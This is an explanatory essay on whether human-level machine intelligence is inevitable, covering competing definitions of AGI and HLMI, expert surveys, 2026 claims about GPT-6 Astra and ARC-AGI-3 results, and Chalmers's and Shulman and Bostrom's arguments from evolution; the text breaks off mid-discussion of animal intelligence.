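# Is human-level machine intelligence inevitable?

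## What "human-level" and "inevitable" mean

Human-level machine intelligence means machines that can do the full range of human cognitive work at least as well as people do. It has been an aim of artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began. In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Promises of human-level AI within a few decades soon followed, as Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, but they were not met. Several AI companies now say they intend to build such machines, and many people, including some who dread the prospect, assume that someone eventually will.

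An event is inevitable only if it happens in every possible course of history. A 95 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence is therefore not enough, because it leaves a 5 percent chance that it never arrives. Someone can expect rapid progress in AI and still deny that human-level machine intelligence is inevitable, because a nuclear war could end the research or governments could ban it. Someone else may think today's methods are a dead end but still consider it inevitable because they expect another thousand years of science to produce better ones.

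### Intelligence, consciousness and neural networks

Intelligence, in most of this debate, is the ability to perform cognitive tasks such as planning a journey or diagnosing an illness. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or tasting coffee. The two may not always occur together. Chess programs beat every human player, though hardly anyone thinks the programs feel anything, while a newborn baby presumably feels hunger but could not do any job. Some accounts of human-level machine intelligence nevertheless include consciousness, which no exam or work trial can check directly. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), for example, lists it among the human qualities that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's term for roughly human-level machine intelligence, would have.

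*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results by any means. So evidence that a machine works quite differently from a brain is not by itself evidence about how well it can perform.

The machines that prompt the question today are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, for instance a coded passage of text into a probability for each possible next word. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, write out a simple version:

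g(x) = C · σ(A · x + b)

Here x is the input, σ is a fixed non-linear function, and A, b and C contain adjustable numbers, the network's parameters. Large models stack many such layers. Training is the process of adjusting the parameters to shrink the average error over n examples,

(ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)) / n

where f(x₁) is the network's answer to the first example, y₁ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. No programmer writes down the rules that the network ends up following. Training computation is the total amount of arithmetic that the process takes, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the quantity of data. Running the finished network, which engineers call inference, takes further computation every time.

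*AI in 2030*, a report by the research group Epoch AI, treats growing computation for training and inference as the basic driver of progress. The scaling hypothesis is the bolder idea that larger models, more data and more computation, perhaps with some design refinements, will lead to something close to general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) identifies it as the dominant research programme of the past decade.

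### What would count as human level

"Human-level" does not set a definite standard on its own. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point, and that human competence is itself an adaptation to a fairly narrow range of tasks. This objection is much weaker once someone specifies which humans, which tasks and at what price, as people who survey experts have had to do.

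Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers who polled AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013, coined the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human." They wanted a test of behaviour, and they avoided "human-level" because the phrase provoked resistance. One expert still replied that he or she couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom also conceded that they should have explained "most", which could refer to most professions or to the professions that most working people have. For example, an economy could have 1,000 professions, 600 of them desk jobs that together employ a third of the workforce. A machine that mastered only those 600 could do most professions, but not the jobs that most people have.

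A later series of surveys kept the name but used a stricter definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ..." Respondents were to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to consider whether the machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. A separate question concerned "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

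An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so HLMI and full automation of labor should arrive at about the same time. Grace and colleagues make this point, and they cannot fully explain why their respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 but gave full automation the same chance only by 2116.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a narrower and more exact definition. It reports a survey of the institute's panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, conducted in April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.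 If a human expert costs $50 an hour, a machine that costs $240 an hour still qualifies, whereas under HLMI it would have to cost less than $50.

| Target | Work covered | Standard of comparison | Permitted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence as Müller and Bostrom worded it | Most human professions | A typical human | No limit stated |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Human workers | Below human cost |
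| Full automation of labor, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Human workers | Below human cost |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times human cost |

Two tasks from the researchers' survey show how the definitions differ. One is to prove, routinely and without help, new theorems fit for top mathematics journals. The other is to install the electrical wiring in a new house after a one-sentence instruction. Suppose a company sells a machine that proves the theorems and does all other desk work better than nine professionals in ten, at three times their cost, but has no body and so cannot do the wiring. This machine is AGI by the panel's definition. It is not HLMI, because it cannot do every task, and its price alone would also disqualify it. It does not meet the definition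 of full automation of labor either, because it cannot do an electrician's job. Whether it meets the older definition by Müller and Bostrom depends on how one counts "most". If the company then withdrew the machine from sale and kept it for its own use, it would no longer be AGI by the panel's definition, even though its abilities had not changed.

Companies and researchers use "AGI" in still other ways. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites this definition alongside one from 1997 that included industrial and military operations. Google DeepMind grades systems by level and, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), treats physical skill as adding to generality but not necessary for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song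 and colleagues, 2025) uses the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that a shared word creates an illusion of agreement. The complaint has some merit, since even specialists switch between definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, defines HLMI in its summary as machines that outperform humans at every task, but in a later chapter as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person.

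The same review distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Most people who discuss inevitability are discussing whether the capability will exist.

### Four claims behind one word

People who call human-level machine intelligence inevitable may mean that it is physically possible, that it will come if science continues, that it will come whatever happens, or that it will come by a given date. An argument that supports one of these claims may give no support to another.

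The most modest claim is that human-level machine intelligence is physically possible. Human brains are physical objects, so matter can certainly be arranged to do human cognitive work; the dispute is over whether a machine can do it. The usual argument from physics has two premises. The first is that a brain is a finite physical system whose changes follow physical laws. The second, a principle from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a universal computer (a quantum computer, in his version) can perfectly simulate any such system. If both premises hold, a computer could in principle simulate a brain.

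Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that AGI is mathematically impossible, reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain, and that even a perfect copy of one brain would not predict the open environment in which the brain has to act. Much of this concedes the point about physics. They say they do not consider the dynamics of such a system uncomputable once known, but they deny that anyone could ever come to know them, which is a claim about the limits of science. Their remark about open environments also does not establish that AGI is impossible, because people cannot predict an open environment either, and a human-level machine has only to cope with it as well as people do.

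Getting from "possible" to "will come if science continues" takes a further premise. Bostrom (2009) proposes a general one in *The Future of Humanity*. Unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, he conjectures, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture, and reasons that neglected routes get easier as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort succeeds. Conditional inevitability applies this conjecture to a single capability, claiming that human-level machine intelligence is certain if science and technology continue.

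Bostrom says the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however much effort people put in. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even as the rest of science continues.

To call human-level AI unconditionally inevitable is to drop the proviso and say that it will come whatever else happens. Few careful writers go that far. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers expects AI of human level "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it, such as a catastrophe or a lasting decision not to build it. His proviso is wider than Bostrom's because it also covers a permanent worldwide ban in an otherwise flourishing scientific civilisation. Such a ban would refute Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture but not Chalmers's claim, which is therefore harder to refute but less informative.

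The survey by Grace and colleagues includes both a conditional and an unconditional forecast. Respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" before the question about HLMI, but not before the question about full automation of labor. This may account for some of the gap of nearly seventy years between the two forecasts, but probably not for most of it, since that would require respondents to think a lasting disruption of science quite likely.

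A claim about when human-level AI will arrive is also different from a claim that it is inevitable. Certainty that it will arrive by 2100 would imply that it is unconditionally inevitable, but forecasters usually give only a probability of arrival by some year, which leaves open the possibility that it never arrives. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions have tended to place human-level AI about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. That record is a reason to distrust the dates, and perhaps a weak sign that the task is harder than it looks, but missed dates do not refute the claim that human-level AI will arrive eventually.

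The possible obstacles affect these claims differently. Human extinction, or a permanent collapse of technical civilisation, would make unconditional inevitability false but not conditional inevitability, which assumes that science continues. Permanent ignorance of how the brain works would threaten the conditional claim only if every route to human-level performance required that knowledge. If human-level work required consciousness and no machine could be conscious, human-level machines would not even be possible. Limits to scaling mainly affect when such machines arrive, unless there is no better method to find. A lasting decision not to build them would make both inevitability claims false, but they would still be physically possible.

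If an existing system already meets one of these definitions, then human-level machine intelligence in that sense is possible and its arrival no longer needs predicting, though this doesn't show that it was inevitable. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2026 that AGI had been achieved, but the test put to him was whether an AI could start a company and grow it to a value of one billion dollars (Fortune, 2026).

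## Whether existing systems already qualify

Huang made the claim again in September 2026, this time about a particular system. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and three days later he posted "AGI has arrived" on X. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that he also mentioned that the model was trained on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Nvidia makes those chips, so he was advertising his own product along with OpenAI's. Still, if he is right under some reasonable definition, AGI in that sense already exists and there is no need to forecast it.

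Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he said he believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra was it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). The agreement used to contain a clause that AGI's arrival would trigger, but a fixed term has replaced it, so OpenAI can now use the word more freely.

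Neither man offered a definition or a test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes the same observation about both statements, then compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed.

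### Proposed tests of general intelligence

The oldest test is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, which a machine passes if people who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a human. The AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for this test. In one such result, from March 2025, judges in an experiment at the University of California San Diego took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. So machines have passed at least one version of Turing's test, but the test covers only conversation.

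The AGI Society also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The test is less useful now, because the designers of a neural network can seldom explain in detail how it produced any of its output. A network can therefore pass because it is opaque, whether or not it is creative.

Other proposals require a body. The best known is the coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes it as requiring a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Astra is software, so it cannot attempt this unless someone connects it to a robot. The Nilsson Employment Test, named after the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, asks whether machines can do the jobs people are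 paid to do, a standard similar to full automation of labor. The AGI Society notes that several proposed dimensions of general intelligence remain untested on Astra.

The results OpenAI did publish are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. On benchmarks for agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating ordinary computer software, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It is hard to judge from these scores whether Astra is at human level, since a competent person might not score 100% either. But they show that a model can solve nearly all of a set of problems that few mathematicians could solve and still fail more than a quarter of a set of computer tasks.

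The most impressive results may also belong to different machines. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society rightly objects to crediting Astra with the discovery. Under some definitions, though, it doesn't matter which machine made it. HLMI concerns what "unaided machines" can accomplish, so a collection of specialised systems could satisfy it between them.

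### ARC-AGI-3

Much of the excitement about Astra came from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark therefore measures learning, using turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve every game. In one, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols, and has to find out by trial and error what the goal is, what each action does and which plan will work.

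ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores from two versions of the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down, and its highest score was 62.7%. The second harness used an adapter that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. With this adapter, Astra's headline score was 99.9%, and it scored at least 96.7% even at the lowest settings for reasoning effort.

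ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. But a person playing one of these games keeps her train of thought from move to move, so the version with the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions under which people played. If the question is whether a machine can do the task at all, the higher score seems the relevant one.

ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, the leading models of the time scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed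 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, a version of Google's Gemini 4 at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached AGI. The games are small and closed. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal, whereas someone who runs a school or settles an estate must deal with other people and with shifting aims. AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the benchmark captures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which are only part of human intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for general intelligence.

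Measuring efficiency within a game also leaves out what a system retains afterward and how much it had to learn beforehand. Astra invented a compact notation for tracking the games, but, as Huxiu points out, it discards such notations after use and cannot build on them in later tasks. A person who learned a hundred games would presumably get better at learning games. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the AI researcher Joscha Bach says he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

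### The argument in *Nature*

Some scholars had concluded months before Astra that AI was at human level. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued this in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They do not require the system to be infallible or competent in every field, because no person is. They also do not require its intelligence to resemble or exceed a human's.

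Chen and his colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson's description of the comment for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and his colleagues hold that large language models (the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT) have reached the first two. They say that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, and without looking inside their heads, so to be consistent we must credit the models too.

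The weak point is the inference from a sample of abilities to all the rest. In people, abilities tend to occur together. Someone who writes a good legal brief can almost certainly also remember next week what a client told her today, so we don't check. With a machine we have to check, because it may have one ability without the other. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who commented on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, makes the related point that a glance is enough to identify an apple in a grocery store, but not if you know that many people have been making imitation apples.

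Maudlin's main objection, an older one, is that an enormous look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input could pass any test conducted by keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. This may well refute the view that intelligence is only behaviour, but it has little force against definitions of HLMI based on the work a machine can do. If a look-up table could do every job better and more cheaply than people, HLMI would have arrived, whether or not we called the table intelligent.

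Other critics think the comment changes its subject partway through. Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, says it defines AGI by comparison with humans but then dismisses the demand for bodily skills as biased in favour of humans. Chen and his colleagues had cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not make him less intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the comment's shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term with its own history. These complaints seem fair, though they mostly show that the comment establishes a weaker conclusion than its title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, suggests.

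Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a reply in *Nature* and a longer version elsewhere. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar environments, and that companies train their models to do well on benchmarks. It cites an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when evidence was thin, the people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway. The paper adds that the models of the time lacked persistent goals, had trouble with long chains of reasoning and needed people to set up and correct their work.

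Part of the reply is now out of date, though its complaint about reliability has held up better. The reply plays down proofs by AI partly because some of the problems were obscure, but OpenAI has now put forward a proof for Navier–Stokes, which is not obscure. ARC-AGI-3 presents exactly the kind of unfamiliar environments at issue. As for human support, Brockman told Stratechery that many of the written instructions OpenAI had carefully built up to guide its models now make Astra perform worse. The reply also points to modest economic effects, such as a forecast that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for given inputs) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But firms can be slow to adopt even a capable machine.

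Others think AI reached the threshold earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because they could attempt almost any task that could be put into words, however badly. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. By his definition, AGI exists but need not be human-level. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, disagrees, and says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. This is an odd objection to human-level intelligence, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel does, and do it faster, would have passed the human level by most standards. His better objection is that Astra still lacks a creative spark.

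### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI could perform eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it cannot. A panel of judges will decide. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

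They expected that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies without invented facts, and mastering almost any new video game within hours. Two are at expert level: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

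This threshold is strict. A system that managed everything in the first two groups would have six points and would still need two more from a list of tasks that nearly every human would fail. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is justified for a standard like "a typical human", but not for HLMI, which requires machines to beat human workers at every task, including writing prize-winning novels.

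Astra's results are relevant to two of the tasks but do not settle whether it can do either. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, although its games are much simpler than commercial ones. The formalised Navier–Stokes proof resembles the last task, but a later clarification suggests testing a system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all 20. The bet leaves out physical work, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the two men did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware.

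### Long tasks and paid work

Most jobs consist of long tasks. A common way to measure progress on them, which METR introduced in 2025, is to time skilled people on a set of tasks and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Huxiu, Astra succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take 70 minutes.

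The drop is steep, and a short calculation shows what it could mean for work that has to be right. METR's method fits a curve on which

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b · ln(T / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, T is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If T is 12 hours, an 80% success rate on 70-minute tasks gives a b of about 0.6. The model would then reach a 95% chance of success only on tasks of about five minutes or less. This estimate is rough because it extends the curve well beyond the two known points. Most employers would not yet leave a model that fails a fifth of 70-minute tasks unsupervised for a week, although people fail at long tasks too, and a second person or model can often check the work.

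There is less evidence from whole jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* surveys simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It treats the gap between tidy test problems and messy real work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Huxiu reports that in one such experiment, an AI running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This is only one shop, and many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first months, but few human managers would keep approving leave that way for long.

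Results on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, would bear directly on the definition of AGI in the company's charter, but OpenAI published none for Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report on the model's scores. OpenAI calls Astra the best model in the world at using a computer. That may well have been true, but a model can be the best at a task and still be worse than a person. The results that Astra's admirers cite come from tasks done on a computer and include no physical work.

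### Which definitions are met

| Definition or test | Verdict for late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Met | Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time |
| Generality without a required level, Agüera y Arcas | Met | Language models can attempt almost any task put into words |
| "Almost all" human cognitive tasks, Chen and colleagues | Disputed | Strong results on a sample of tasks, doubtful inference to the rest |
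| Any human skill, learned as efficiently, ARC Prize | Disputed | Met in small closed games, not shown elsewhere |
| Most professions at a typical level, Müller and Bostrom | Disputed, probably unmet | Long tasks are unreliable and many professions are physical |
| Most economically valuable work, OpenAI's charter | Disputed, probably unmet | The same, and no GDPval result for Astra |
| A well-educated adult's abilities, *A Definition of AGI* | Unmet at its October 2025 scoring | GPT-5 scored 57% |
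| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Unmet | It requires near-expert work in every desk occupation |
| HLMI and full automation of labor, Grace and colleagues | Unmet | They cover every task or occupation, including physical ones |

Two of these verdicts could change soon. *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-5, which is now an old model, and the score was low partly because GPT-5 could not store new long-term memories. Better long-term memory would raise the score considerably, though Astra's tendency to discard its own notations suggests that the weakness remained in September.

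Existing systems come closer to meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition than the other strict ones, because it excludes physical work and has a lenient cost requirement. But it covers every desk occupation, so a system that cannot handle even one of them fails. Astra is very unlikely to qualify, given its scores on agent benchmarks and its record on long tasks. Models released since Astra are stronger, and such gaps may not last, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about four months.

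HLMI and full automation of labor are much further off. Neither would be achieved even if machines took over every desk job tomorrow, because people would still have to do physical work such as wiring houses. The remaining question for forecasters is whether machines will ever reliably do the whole range of human work, first at a desk and then, for the strictest definitions, physical work as well.

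## The argument that it will come unless something prevents it

Chalmers argued in 2010 that human-level AI will come before long, "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it. He was mainly interested in what would happen afterwards, when machines more intelligent than people design even more intelligent ones. That process cannot begin until machines match people, so he defended the premise that human-level AI will come separately.

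Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, judged by its behaviour. This is a lower standard than HLMI. "Before long" means within centuries, a period he chose to keep the claim conservative. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. His timetable now looks cautious. Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and from models based on computing trends fall in the 2030s. Chalmers's claim could still be true even if those estimates are a hundred years too early.

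He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are failures of will. For example, people might lose interest in building AI, or decide that it is dangerous and block the research. This division rests on the view that someone who is able to do a thing, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. So a civilisation that is able to build AI but never does must have lacked either the motivation or the opportunity.

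The conclusion is therefore deliberately conditional. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might destroy humanity first, Chalmers replied in 2012 that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion. The possibility of a nuclear war doesn't refute his argument, because he doesn't claim that AI will come whatever happens.

A claim that something will happen unless something prevents it may be empty. "I will win this race unless something stops me" is true of every runner if being slow counts as being stopped. Chalmers avoids this problem by limiting defeaters to things that keep people from using a capacity they have. If engineers worked on AI for a thousand years, in peace and with plenty of money, and failed because the problem was beyond them, that failure would not involve a defeater, and Chalmers would be wrong. He admits that the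 boundary between being kept from using a capacity and lacking it is blurry. If human-level AI needed more energy than the Earth could supply, one could call that either an unfavourable circumstance or a lack of capacity.

So the substantive claim is that people will acquire the capacity. Chalmers gives two arguments for it, one from evolution and one from the possibility of copying the brain.

### The evolution argument

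The argument from evolution is short:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and did so mechanically, without miracles.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The argument is that engineers have foresight and understand what they are making, while natural selection has neither. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been making a similar argument since the 1970s. He thought animal brains showed that machine intelligence was possible, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it.

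Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument. In one, engineers would literally repeat evolution inside a computer, by generating many candidate programs, keeping the best and varying them. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power this would take. They allow a generous 10²⁵ neurons for all the animals alive at one time, and suppose that the computer must get through a billion years of neural activity in a single year. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so the total would be

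10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

Allowing for other models, they give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers were improving tenfold about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add about 15 factors of ten, just enough to reach the bottom of the range.

Engineers could surely be more efficient than natural selection. It also produced immune systems and digestion, and it often selected against large brains because they use a lot of energy and mature slowly. But nobody knows whether cutting out the waste would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or 25, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that it would be enough. The question matters less now than in 2012, because companies train neural networks instead of simulating evolution.

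The other version uses evolution only as evidence of how hard the problem is:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will probably build human-level machine intelligence before long.

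Shulman and Bostrom grant that engineers will probably solve a problem that is not extremely difficult. They are more careful about comparing engineers with evolution, because the comparison depends on optimism about human ingenuity and so needs other support. Someone optimistic enough does not need the evolution argument, because she expects engineers to solve even the problems that blind evolution would find extremely hard. The record since 2012 supports some optimism. Engineers have built programs that hold conversations and prove theorems, abilities that evolution has produced in only one living species.

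### Why our own existence proves little

Most of Shulman and Bostrom's paper is about whether the fact that evolution produced human intelligence shows that doing so was not hard. They compare two possibilities. In the first, which they call Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with an intelligent species. In the second, Hard Intelligence, evolution requires such extraordinary luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces an intelligent species.

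In both cases, everyone who is around to ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds containing observers get observed. It is as if you could interview only lottery winners. All of them would report having won, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million, so their reports would not help you to work out the odds. In terms of probability,

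odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if non-hard) / P(evidence if hard).

If the evidence is "we find that intelligence evolved on our planet", both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think your mere existence is evidence about how many observers there are. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this.

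According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers who actually exist. Until you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, since heads would put everybody there and tails only one person in a hundred. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. On this view, you should initially think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings you back to even odds.

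Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is hard to evolve, as in the lottery-winner case. The Self-Indication Assumption favours Non-hard Intelligence, the hypothesis that intelligence is not hard to evolve, by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that many more planets would contain people like us if it were true. Even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on Non-hard Intelligence.

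Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the Self-Indication Assumption. But it is suspicious that the assumption settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. It also has the odd consequence that if you give any chance to the idea that the world contains infinitely many observers like you, you must be certain of it. The evolution argument would be stronger if the biological evidence supported it without this assumption.

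### Crows, octopuses and evolutionary timing

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence, and whatever it requires, evolved once in our own ancestry. It gives no reason to expect similar abilities in other branches of the tree of life. If similar abilities evolved there independently, which biologists call convergent evolution, they were probably not so hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories and use tools. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a crow named Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, crows and parrots perform about as well as chimpanzees, though their brains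 weigh at most 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs around 400. Birds and mammals diverged about 324 million years ago and developed quite different forebrains. Yet the *NSF Workshop Report*, on measuring intelligent behaviour in animals, reports signs that part of the bird brain processes information in columns, much as the mammalian cortex does.

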